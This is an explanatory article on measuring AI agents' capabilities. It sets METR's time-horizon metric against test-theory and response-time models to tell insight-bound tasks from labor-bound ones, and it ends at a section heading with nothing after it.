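# Insight and labor in AI capability measurement: telling tasks that need a rare idea from tasks that need many steps

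## Two ways a task can be hard, and why one number hides them

Researchers measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mainly by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. To compare systems across several years, they also need a scale that runs from easy tasks to hard ones. In 2025, the research nonprofit METR proposed ranking tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, so an eight-hour task counts as harder than a ten-minute one.

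Two tasks can each take a person eight hours for different reasons. One engineer spends the day making several hundred small changes to a program, none of them difficult. Another spends the day on a single bug, rejecting a dozen explanations before finding the right one late in the afternoon and fixing the program in ten minutes. A colleague with the right idea could have saved the second engineer nearly the whole day, but could have saved the first almost no time.

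An insight-bound task is hard mainly because it requires an idea that few solvers find; the rest is short or routine. Getting a sofa up a narrow staircase can be insight-bound, if the sofa fits only when stood on end. A labor-bound task is hard because it has many steps, though each is within the solver's reach. Examples are typing out a handwritten cookbook and renaming a function in three hundred files without breaking any of them. Most real work falls somewhere between the two. Where a task falls also depends on the solver, since a trick that a newcomer has to invent may be routine for a specialist.

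### How the time horizon works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster.

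Skilled people then did most of the tasks against the clock. A task's human completion time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating; where there was no usable time, a researcher estimated one. Next came the AI agents, which are language models with tools for running commands and editing files. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt. Finally the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to each agent's successes against the logarithm of human completion time:

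chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's human completion time, and β and h are fitted. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half.

For an agent with a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms, the formula gives a success rate of 86% on one-hour tasks, 65% on four-hour tasks and 35% on sixteen-hour tasks. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of a little over an hour and a half. A slope of 0.6 is about the average on METR's tasks, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

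In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) described the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may work for much less than eight hours, because agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

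The human times are rough. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Counting only successful attempts adds a bias that is probably largest for insight-bound tasks. If ten engineers try a problem, eight give up after a full day, and two see the trick within an hour, the recorded length is under an hour. Kwa and colleagues left failures out because some people got bored, some lacked the particular expertise, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early. They acknowledge that this shortens the recorded times, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded.

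The logistic curve comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate solvers' ability and tasks' difficulty together from who solved what. Exam designers use these models to compare questions and candidates. In the most basic version, the Rasch model, the formula is:

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

A solver whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Kwa and colleagues kept this form, with a slope for each agent, but changed where the difficulty comes from. In an exam model, the statistician infers a latent difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In METR's model, difficulty is the logarithm of human completion time, so two tasks that take people equally long are equally difficult by definition. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also estimated latent difficulties from METR's data in *On the estimation and validity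 of AI time horizons*. They found that these difficulties rise with human time overall, but hardly at all between two and thirty minutes.

### Two eight-hour tasks

Consider two tasks that each take a human expert eight hours. The first is to move a large program to a new database in 96 five-minute steps. Each step builds on the one before, and a single mistake ruins the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability r^96. To have a 50% chance of completing the task, it needs r = 0.5^(1/96), or about 99.28%.

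The second task is to fix a program that prints a wrong total a few times a year. The expert spends seven hours and fifty minutes looking for the cause and ten minutes writing the fix. The agent thinks of the cause in half of its attempts, and whenever it does, it writes the fix without trouble.

The agent scores 50% on both. For METR's curve they are the same observation: eight hours, half of the attempts successful.

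Suppose the developer trains a more careful version of the agent, cutting the error rate per step in half, from 0.72% to 0.36%. The chance of getting through all 96 steps rises to 0.9964^96, about 71%. The agent still succeeds at the second task half the time, because it is no more likely to think of the cause. Even if the ten minutes of writing count as two more steps that can go wrong, its success rate on that task rises by less than half a percentage point.

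The success rate rises only from 50% to 71%, but on a suite of tasks like the first, the careful agent's horizon would double from eight hours to sixteen, because it can complete about 192 steps before its chance of success falls to 50%. On a suite of tasks like the second, its horizon would not change. On a mixed suite, the gain would be somewhere in between, and the horizon alone would not show which tasks had produced it.

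Estimating difficulty from successes and failures does not by itself solve the problem. Another agent, with the original error rate but better at finding causes, could score 50% on the database and 71% on the wrong total. In the Rasch model, the easier of two tasks is easier for every solver. But the careful agent scores higher on the database than on the wrong total, and the other agent does the opposite, so no pair of difficulties fits both. One of the questions Nguyen and Fithian list for anyone who wants to rely on time horizons is whether one number per agent and one per task are enough. They assume the answer is yes and go on to other questions.

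The 96-step arithmetic follows a model by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fits METR's results roughly as well as the logistic curve does. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of success at eight hours has a 25% chance at sixteen. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as the work proceeds. Hamilton's typical estimate gives about a 35% chance at sixteen hours. Some of this decline in the failure rate could come from averaging over tasks with different failure rates. Agents also catch some of their own mistakes, which a chain of all-or-nothing steps leaves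 out. The 71% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for a real agent, but the second task stays at 50% whichever model describes the first.

### Which long jobs count as long tasks

The database job counts as an eight-hour task only because its steps depend on one another. METR treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand parallel copies of a model, could share out the problems. The same goes for searching ten million words of text for particular details. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

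This rule excludes bulk work, the purest kind of labor, but keeps long chains of dependent steps. How it applies to tasks that need an insight is less clear. Ten people can look for the same idea at once, and the search ends when one of them finds it, so much of the eight hours spent on the wrong total could arguably be split too.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said that METR wants to factor out expertise and get closer to the number of actions a task requires, because models could already answer olympiad questions but still failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that this may hide real differences in difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about equally long for people who can do them, yet the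 equation seems harder. Rein replied that other benchmarks already cover the kind of difficulty that few people can overcome. That is a fair defense of leaving insight out, but timing people only partly does so, since hours spent searching for an idea count as much as hours spent carrying it out. Rein conceded that METR had found the number of actions hard to pin down.

### Difficulties that can pass for insight

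When an agent fails a task that has few steps, it often lacks something more ordinary than an idea.

A model that fails a task may have lacked knowledge. One of METR's tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Researchers have published attacks on the original, and a solver has to know which one to adapt. Rein said the task relies more on expertise than on serial actions. Knowledge of a particular project matters too. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One issue took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer five, because the maintainer was familiar with the code.

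Vague instructions can have the same effect. Much of the difficulty in real work is deciding what to do, and METR's tasks mostly leave this out because they state their goals clearly. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes some of this difficulty in its 108 computer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Some of the tasks require the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information, but agents tended to guess instead. An agent that guesses wrong about an expense claim needed to ask a question, which doesn't take a rare idea.

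Weak perception is easier to recognize, at least for someone who watches the agent work. In 2025 METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. Inaccurate mouse clicks were one possible cause, since the original *OSWorld* had traced 75% of failures to them. The 2026 agents in *OSWorld 2.0* rarely had trouble with basic control of the screen, but they still often struggled with jobs that people find easy.

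Limited checking is the hardest of these to tell from the need for insight. Kwa and colleagues report that two of the tasks that gave models the most trouble for their length involved guessing a hidden function when each test used up part of a limited budget. An agent with unlimited tests could try a hundred candidates and keep the one that fits, but an agent with few tests has to choose well from the start. If it fails, it may never have thought of the right function, or it may have thought of it but lacked the budget to check.

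### Forecasts of automated research

The distinction matters most to people who use time horizons to predict when AI systems will do AI research themselves. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029. They chose a month partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI system that outperforms most experts who have a month for a task would also be able to make new scientific discoveries. They thought substantial automation of AI research was likely even earlier, once horizons reached tens of hours. By May 2026, METR was already warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Whether a long horizon leads to discoveries depends on what made it long. Research takes ideation (producing new candidate ideas) and judgment (choosing well among options without quick or clear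 feedback), as well as long stretches of coding and experiment. If horizons grew mainly because agents make fewer slips per step, laboratories would do engineering much faster, but people would still supply the ideas, and the pace of research would come to depend on them. If agents also got better at finding ideas, the same rise in the horizon could mean that AI systems were close to setting their own research directions. METR made a related point in 2025, writing that the date and speed of automation will probably depend on progress in the last skills that AI systems acquire.

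## Test theory: separating how hard an item is from how long it takes

Exam designers had to separate length from difficulty because a student can fail an exam by running out of time or by not knowing how to answer the questions. In 1950 the psychologist Harold Gulliksen described the two extremes. A pure speed test has an unlimited number of items (single test questions) so easy that everyone gets them right, such as one-digit sums. The score is the number of items a person finishes in a fixed time, or the time a person needs to finish a fixed number. A pure power test has a fixed number of items of varying difficulty and no time limit, and the score is the number of right answers.

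Labor and insight fit this scheme only loosely. A power item can be hard because it requires an obscure fact rather than an insight. A mistake in the 96-step database job ruins the whole task, whereas on a speed test it loses only one item. Real tests are also never purely speed or power tests, as van der Linden (2009) points out in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*. Even good students get some easy sums wrong, and two people with the same score on a power test may have taken very different times. But paper exams gave statisticians little more than right and wrong answers, and two influential models are designed to explain an item's difficulty from those alone.

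### Adding up the operations

In the basic item response formula, each item has a difficulty, but nothing explains where it comes from. The linear logistic test model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, builds the difficulty out of the operations that the item requires:

difficulty of item i = (qᵢ₁ × η₁) + (qᵢ₂ × η₂) + … + (qᵢₚ × ηₚ)

Here qᵢⱼ is the number of times item i uses operation j, and ηⱼ is the difficulty of that operation. Experts fill in the q values in advance, and the statistician estimates the η values from who solved which items. Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, describe Fischer's first application of the model, to a test of 29 calculus problems involving eight operations, such as the quotient rule and differentiating a sine. Six of the eight contributed significantly to difficulty. The item difficulties that Fischer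 calculated from the operations correlated at 0.87 with the Rasch model's item-by-item estimates.

Some later applications come close to comparing labor with something less routine. In 2011 Zeuch, Holling and Kuhn studied puzzles in which each symbol may appear only once in every row and column. They separated the number of steps from the number of rows and columns a solver has to consider at once. Considering three or four at once added more difficulty than an extra step did, while considering two added less. In the same year Chen, MacDonald and Leu analyzed fraction problems that 2,612 Taiwanese students had attempted. Of six operations, applying judgment and providing interpretations were the hardest, and computation and routine problems were the easiest.

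The model measures difficulty in logits, which are units of log odds. One extra logit of difficulty divides a solver's odds of success by about 2.7. In an invented example, each routine step adds 0.1 logits. The first task consists of 32 such steps, so its difficulty is 32 × 0.1 = 3.2. The second has 12 such steps and also needs one rare idea worth 2 logits, so its difficulty is 12 × 0.1 + 2 = 3.2. A solver with an ability of 3.2 has a 50% chance of success at either task, and one with an ability of 4.2 has a 73% chance. Testing more people would not distinguish the tasks, because the model gives each person the same chance of success on both.

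Only the list of operations distinguishes the two tasks, and someone has to draw it up beforehand. This is feasible for routine steps because the same step appears in many items, and its estimated difficulty has to fit all of them. A rare idea may appear in only one item. Its estimated difficulty is then whatever remains after subtracting the routine steps, here 3.2 − 1.2 = 2 logits, and the figure would be the same if the item were hard because it was badly worded. The model also requires fewer operations than items. If each of thirty items needed its own idea, the ideas alone would add up to thirty operations, which is already too many.

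Lists can be wrong for ordinary material too. Around 1980 Kubinger broke the questions on a university statistics exam into operations, such as checking whether data are normally distributed or come in matched pairs. The list could not account for the questions' difficulty until he added each question's position in the booklet and the length of its text. In 2008 Sonnleitner had similar trouble with a German reading test, where one of the missing factors was the number of answer options. Baghaei and Kubinger warn that a list revised after the results are in may fit only that sample, so it must be confirmed on a new one.

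### Multiplying the chances

Fischer's model gives each solver a single ability, so it cannot describe someone who is careful but short of ideas. Other models allow several abilities but usually add them up, so great strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, argue that adding abilities is wrong for a task whose later stages depend on the earlier ones. Skill at the last stage helps little if the solver reaches it with a wrong result.

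Susan Embretson had proposed an alternative when she published as Susan Whitely. The model that Whitely (1980) set out in *Multicomponent latent trait models for ability tests* multiplies the chances of getting through each component:

chance of success = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂) × …

Each θ is the solver's ability on one component, and each b is the difficulty of that component in the item. Suppose a solver has a 20% chance of finding the idea that a task needs and, if it finds the idea, a 95% chance of carrying it out. The chance of success is 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%. Perfect execution would raise it only to 20%, while doubling the chance of finding the idea would raise it to 38%. The model gives each solver two abilities, so unlike the Rasch model, it can also describe the careful agent and the inventive agent from the previous section.

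Whitely's way of measuring the components was as useful as the formula. Participants first answered multiple-choice verbal analogies, such as "glove is to hand as sock is to what?" Later they saw the same analogies without the answers and had to state the rule. In another task, they received a correct rule and had to pick the answer that followed from it. This last task is an early form of hint test, which gives solvers the key idea and measures how much of the difficulty disappears. If people fail an analogy but choose the right answer once they have the rule, finding the rule was the obstacle.

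The design also provides a check on the theory. Writing P for the product of the component chances, the full model is:

chance of success = a × P + g × (1 − P)

Here a is the chance of solving the whole item after passing every component, and g is the chance of solving it after failing at least one. If success depended only on passing every component, a would be 1 and g would be 0. A low value of a suggests that the item needs something missing from the list of components. A high value of g suggests that people can guess the answer or reach it some other way.

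Maris later used the model to compare producing ideas with judging them, on a very small scale, in a 1995 reanalysis of data on synonym questions. The analysis treated each question as two components, thinking of a candidate word and evaluating whether it fits. Thinking of the word mattered far more to success.

Subtasks like these take extra work to design and administer, and ordinary test data do not include them. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the components from the final answers alone, but Embretson and Yang's *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* describes this as more exploratory, because the meaning of each component is then not set in advance. The original model suited tests whose items all involve the same stages. The paper extends it to broader tests, such as school achievement tests, in which different items need different components.

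### What makes a matrix puzzle hard

Labor and insight can be hard to separate even in a small puzzle. Each item in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used nonverbal intelligence test, shows a pattern of figures with one piece missing. The solver has to work out the pattern's rules and choose the missing piece. In 1990 the psychologists Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell studied college students' eye movements, errors and spoken reasoning on the test. They then wrote two computer programs, one that performed like the median student in the sample and one that performed like the best.

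All the students worked through the puzzles in small steps, finding one regularity at a time. High scorers differed from low scorers mainly in their ability to induce abstract relations and to manage a large set of goals in working memory. Inducing an abstract relation looks like insight, because a solver who never thinks of that kind of rule cannot finish. Managing many goals is closer to labor. A puzzle with four simple rules requires four searches of the same kind, but the solver also has to remember the rules already found while looking for the next.

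In Embretson's own matrix test, the number of rules and their level also strongly predicted how hard an item was. But Embretson treated both as demands on working memory. If so, an abstract rule may be hard because it takes more effort to keep in mind, not because few people think of it. We can't tell which explanation is right from item difficulty alone.

The balance also shifts with experience. People who know the types of rules in advance do better on matrix puzzles. In *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023) suspect that people can also learn the rules while taking the test. Their participants were applicants to German medical schools, and the same types of rules recurred throughout the test. Able applicants might have worked out the rules on early items and reused them later.

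An item's estimated difficulty therefore depends on both the item and the people who took it. Fischer's model can hide this, because it works only if the Rasch model roughly fits. In 1987 Green and Smith suggested first deleting the people and items that do not fit, which removes solvers with a different strategy. That may be reasonable for someone writing an exam, but those solvers are the ones of interest when comparing people with AI systems.

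### Time as a second measurement

Computerized testing made it easy to record how long each answer takes, but those times are hard to interpret without knowing how much work each item requires. Van der Linden illustrates this with two sums, 375 + 229 and 375 + 229 + 58 + 79. If one person does the short sum in 9 seconds and another does the long one in 13, the second person may well be the faster worker. The long sum takes more time but is hardly more difficult, since anyone who can add the three-digit numbers will have little trouble adding the two-digit ones.

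Just as a car's speed is distance divided by time, a test taker's speed is the amount of labor in the item divided by the time spent on it. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives:

expected value of ln t = β − τ

Here t is the time spent, τ is the person's speed on a logarithmic scale, and β is the item's time intensity, or how much time it requires. Increasing τ by ln 2 (about 0.69) halves the expected time on every item.

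Van der Linden published a model of this kind for response times in 2006. A year later, van der Linden (2007), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, joined it to an item response model. At the lower level, a person's ability and an item's difficulty determine the chance of a right answer, while the person's speed and the item's time intensity determine the time, apart from random variation. The upper level describes how these quantities vary together. Across items, it gives the correlation between difficulty b and time intensity β:

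correlation = covariance of b and β / (standard deviation of b × standard deviation of β)

Across people, it gives the correlation between ability and speed in the same way.

The two invented tasks are equally difficult, at 3.2 logits, but they differ in time intensity. Suppose a person of average speed (τ = 0) needs one minute for each routine step. On the second task, the person also spends two minutes looking for the idea, then carries on with whatever has come to mind. The first task takes 32 minutes and the second takes 14, so their time intensities are ln 32 = 3.47 and ln 14 = 2.64. Someone twice as fast needs 16 and 7 minutes, so the difference in log time is still 0.83.

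The method works here because the search for the idea is short. If people usually searched for 20 minutes, the second task would also take 32 minutes, and the two tasks would match in both time intensity and difficulty. Measuring time separately can identify a short task that is hard for its length, but it cannot distinguish between the two eight-hour tasks in the previous section.

On real exams, difficulty and time intensity are related, but not closely enough for one to stand in for the other. van der Linden reports these estimates:

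| Test | Correlation of item difficulty with time intensity | Correlation of ability with speed |
|---|---|---|
| US armed services aptitude test, arithmetic | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| US accountants' licensing exam | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Graduate Management Admission Test, quantitative section | −0.33 | −0.25 |

Even in the arithmetic test, time intensity accounts for only about 42% of the variation in difficulty (0.65 squared). On the management test, the harder questions tended to take less time. These figures do not refute METR's use of human time as a stand-in for difficulty, because exam items vary far less in length than METR's tasks, and correlations are usually stronger over a wider range. The exam results apply better to tasks of similar length, where human time may be a poor predictor of which task is harder.

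Total times on the arithmetic test can also mislead, because they make abler people look slow. Abler people spent more time on the test, even though ability and speed were almost unrelated. The test was adaptive, so a computer gave harder items to people who were doing well. According to an earlier version of van der Linden's framework, issued in 2005, those people took longer because harder items also involved more labor.

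All of this depends on the model's assumption that time and correctness are unrelated once a person's ability and speed and the item's properties are known. This was nearly true on the accountants' exam, where departures from the assumption shifted the times by less than half a second on average, on items that took about a minute. It seems doubtful for puzzles that need an idea, because people who see the idea may finish early, while people who don't may keep trying and still fail.

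### When taking longer goes with success

Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014), in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, studied how the time people spend on a task relates to their success. They used data from 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in the German field test of PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills. The participants worked on a computer with no overall time limit. Between them, they attempted 49 reading tasks, such as finding the latest arrival time in a list of preschool rules, and 18 problem-solving tasks, such as going through search results and bookmarking the job sites that required neither a fee nor registration.

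The researchers estimated how the log odds of success changed with the logarithm of time spent. The effect was −0.61 for an average reading task, where quicker answers were more often right, and +0.56 for an average problem-solving task, where slower answers were more often right. The effect also varied with difficulty and skill within each domain. In reading, it was −1.90 for a skilled reader on an easy task and +0.55 for a poor reader on a hard one. In problem solving, it ranged from −0.62 for a strong solver on an easy task to +1.69 for a weak solver on a hard one.

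Goldhammer and colleagues explain the pattern by how much of the work is automatic. A fluent reader gets an easy question right almost at once, so a long time suggests that something has gone wrong. Someone who has to plan and check each step benefits from taking more time. But the problem-solving tasks were also much harder than the reading tasks, which makes the two difficult to compare. An average person had a 33% chance of solving an average problem-solving task and a 65% chance of getting an average reading task right. People also chose their own pace, so the data cannot show that slowing down would have helped them. More motivated people may have both worked longer and thought harder.

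In computer logs from 182 people doing the job-site task, total time had no clear relation to success, but time on some pages did. More time on the two pages that met the criteria was associated with success (+0.96), and more time on the search results page was associated with failure (−1.78). Time on the three unsuitable pages had no clear relation to either. Total time can hide these patterns because two people with the same total could have spent it differently, one checking the suitable pages and the other looking through the search results.

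The finding for problem solving has held up. *Automatic for the kids*, a study of how efficiently schoolchildren process spoken language, cites two later studies. An analysis of the main PIAAC survey again found a positive effect of time, stronger on harder items. In a study of 2,000 Finnish youths, those who reasoned better both spent more time on complex problems and solved more of them.

The direction of the effect does not reliably show whether a task needs insight. The effect should be positive on tasks that need careful labor, where taking more time helps, as it did in the job-site task. It should be negative on tasks that need insight, where people who see the answer should be quick. Some of the results from Krämer and colleagues fit this pattern. Among 2,640 medical school applicants, the effect was −0.60 for matrix puzzles, −0.23 for numerical reasoning and −0.08 for science knowledge.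 But easy reading questions also produce a strong negative effect, and they require no rare idea. Verbal reasoning had a positive effect of 0.34, although applicants found it about as difficult as the matrices. Individual differences in the verbal effect were also unreliable, with a correlation of 0.04 between the two halves of the test.

Quick answers to the matrix puzzles were generally more accurate, but among the weakest applicants working on the hardest puzzles, slower answers were more likely to be right.

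## What solving times and repeated attempts reveal about the number of steps

Two tasks can take the same time on average but differ in how much the time varies between attempts. When a task has many small steps, the quick steps and slow ones tend to cancel out, so most people take about the same time. On a task that depends on one idea, some people finish in a minute and others take an hour.

### Counting stages from the spread

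The psychologists Frank Restle and James Davis published a model of this in 1962. Davis (1961), in *Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving*, a doctoral thesis written under Restle, derives it by dividing time into very short intervals. In each interval the solver has the same small chance of completing the current stage, however long that stage has already lasted. As the intervals shrink, the wait for one stage comes to follow an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are equal. Call both of them 1/λ. For k independent stages in a row, the means add up, and so do the variances (the squares of the standard deviations):

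mean time = k / λ

standard deviation = √k / λ

standard deviation / mean = 1 / √k

The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 1 for a single idea and 0.2 for 25 stages. Suppose two puzzles each take an hour on average. If the first needs a single idea, 39% of solvers finish within half an hour and 14% need more than two hours. If the second has 25 stages, the standard deviation of its solving times is 12 minutes, and nearly everyone takes between half an hour and an hour and a half. We can therefore estimate the number of stages from the data as k = (mean / standard deviation)².

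Davis tried this on 178 university students, who worked alone on three word puzzles with up to 12 minutes for each. In the first, they had to think of splitting a rope lengthwise to escape from a dungeon. The second was a trick question, and the third involved measuring out gold dust with containers of three sizes. Davis guessed how many stages each puzzle had before looking at the times.

| Puzzle | Guess | Stages estimated from solving times | Same, after subtracting reading time |
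|---|---|---|---|
| Rope | 1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Trick question | 2 or 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Gold dust | 3 or 4 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

The estimates put the puzzles in the expected order, and the one-idea puzzle came out close to one stage. The predicted curves passed a test of fit on all three puzzles, though only narrowly on the rope puzzle before the correction for reading time. The test was lenient, because Davis had fitted the curves to the same data. The estimates are also sensitive to small corrections. Subtracting 90 seconds instead of 42 from the gold dust puzzle's solving times, to account for reading, lowers its estimate from 5.0 stages to 3.8.

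The time limit matters more, because it removes the slowest solutions, which narrows the spread of times and makes the estimated number of stages too high. Davis used only the times of people who solved the puzzle, and for the gold dust puzzle that was only 44%. If a puzzle needed a single idea and 44% of people had it before time ran out, an estimate from the solvers' times alone would be about 2.5 stages instead of one.

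Differences between people bias the estimate the other way. If some people are twice as fast as others at everything, their times will vary widely even on pure routine. In its March post on modelling assumptions, METR estimated that the logarithm of the time people take on the same task has a standard deviation of 0.78. That makes the standard deviation of the times themselves about 0.92 of the mean, so the formula gives 1.2 stages. Taken literally, this result would mean that almost every task in the suite depends on a single idea, including those that consist of hours of ordinary programming. METR also found no clear sign that the spread varied from task to task, whereas the stage model implies a narrower spread on tasks with more steps. The most likely explanation is that differences in skill and familiarity hide any effect of the number of steps.

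To remove those differences, a researcher would need the same person to solve the same puzzle many times with no memory of earlier attempts. People remember the answer, so psychologists compared individuals with groups instead.

### Five people looking for one idea

If one person has a chance p of finding an idea, and a group succeeds as soon as any member finds it, the chance for a group of n people is:

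chance of group success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2 and n = 5, all five people fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the group succeeds 67% of the time. Lorge and Solomon (1955) proposed this formula in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* to test a popular claim that discussion makes groups better at solving problems. They suspected that a group of four did better than one person only because it had four chances of including someone who could solve the problem.

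The formula does not depend on the number of steps. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a task, five people working separately have a 67% chance of at least one success, whether the task needs one idea or a thousand keystrokes. The number of steps matters only when people can build on each other's progress. Lorge and Solomon's second version applies the formula to each stage separately and multiplies the results. If the same task has two equally hard stages, each person has a √0.2, or 45%, chance of getting through each one. At least one of the five then gets through a given stage 95% of the time, so the group solves the whole task 90% of the time.

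They checked both versions against an experiment Marjorie Shaw published in 1932, in which 21 individuals and five groups of four tried three puzzles. The one-stage formula predicted group success rates of 46%, 0% and 33%, and the actual rates were 60%, 60% and 40%. The error was large on the second puzzle, which three groups solved but no individual did. But with only five groups, each counts for 20 percentage points.

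A two-stage model fitted better, and one of the puzzles suggests why. Three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a boat that holds three, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there. According to Lorge and Solomon, the solver first has to realize that the boat should carry only one couple at a time, and the rest is "repetitious knitting." Of the 21 individuals, 13 got the first move wrong, while none of the groups did. The puzzle is close to the definition of an insight-bound task. However, Lorge and Solomon chose several of the probabilities in their full two-stage model to match Shaw's results, so its good fit is weak evidence for two stages.

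Davis ran a larger test with 22 groups of four. Under the one-stage formula, 94% of groups should solve the trick question and 90% the gold dust puzzle within the time limit, but only 77% solved each. Assuming two stages made the predictions worse. Davis got a good fit on all three puzzles by instead assuming that members on the wrong track take up their full share of the group's time. Hoppe (1962), in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, also found that members interfered with each other to some extent, and found no sign that working together helped. The success rate of a group that talks is therefore a poor guide to the number of ideas a problem needs.

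### How an agent's success falls with task length

AI agents do not have these problems, because a developer can run the same agent on the same task repeatedly, with no memory of earlier runs and no communication between runs. The time an agent takes is less useful, since it depends heavily on which company's computers run the model. METR does not report this time, but it has success rates on tasks of many lengths.

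Toby Ord's constant-hazard model connects those rates to steps. If the hazard, the chance of failing in the next minute of human work, never changes, then:

chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

The 50% horizon h acts as a half-life, so the success rate halves each time task length increases by h. This curve roughly fits the data, which Ord took as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks where failing any one means failing the whole task. This describes labor-bound tasks with constant per-step reliability.

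The constant-hazard model also predicts the 80% horizon. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, which is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent when Ord wrote, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The difference was within the margin of error, but the constant-hazard model has fit later data less well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) analyzed 20 AI models in METR's newer data, and for 19 of them the fitted 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. A constant hazard would have given an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

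Part of this gap comes from METR's method. The logistic curve it fits flattens sharply when an agent fails a few very easy tasks. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two, close to a quarter of the 50% horizon. Fitting other reasonable curves raises recent 80% horizons to as much as double. Errors in the human times probably lower the 80% horizons too. METR has also warned that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, because the same two fitted numbers determine the whole curve. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argues that 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The size of the correction depends on whether the horizon is meant to describe a task of typical difficulty for its length or one picked at random.

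The other reply is the falling hazard that Ord accepted in February. Hamilton (2026) arrived at it by fitting a Weibull curve, which adds one number, κ:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was 0.37. With κ = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, or 1.8 hours for an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. If so, much of the difficulty lies at the start, as it would on a task that depends on seeing the right approach.

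But a curve drawn through many different tasks cannot show what happens within one of them. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on half of all tasks and 32 hours on the other half. It solves 45% of eight-hour tasks and 36% of sixteen-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 45% at eight hours would imply 20% at sixteen. The failure rate seems to fall with length, although it is constant on every task, because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's logistic curve could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. The same curve could even come from tasks whose failure rates rise.

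One way around the problem is to vary the length of a task while keeping its kind the same. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports more than 10,000 such runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task, the best-fitting curve was geometric decay, the pattern that a constant chance of failure per step produces. In the other eight, success fell more abruptly, with strong models staying near perfect up to some length and then failing. Neither pattern looks like a failure rate that falls as the work proceeds, which makes it more likely that the falling rate in METR's data comes from mixing tasks.

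### When the same agent tries again

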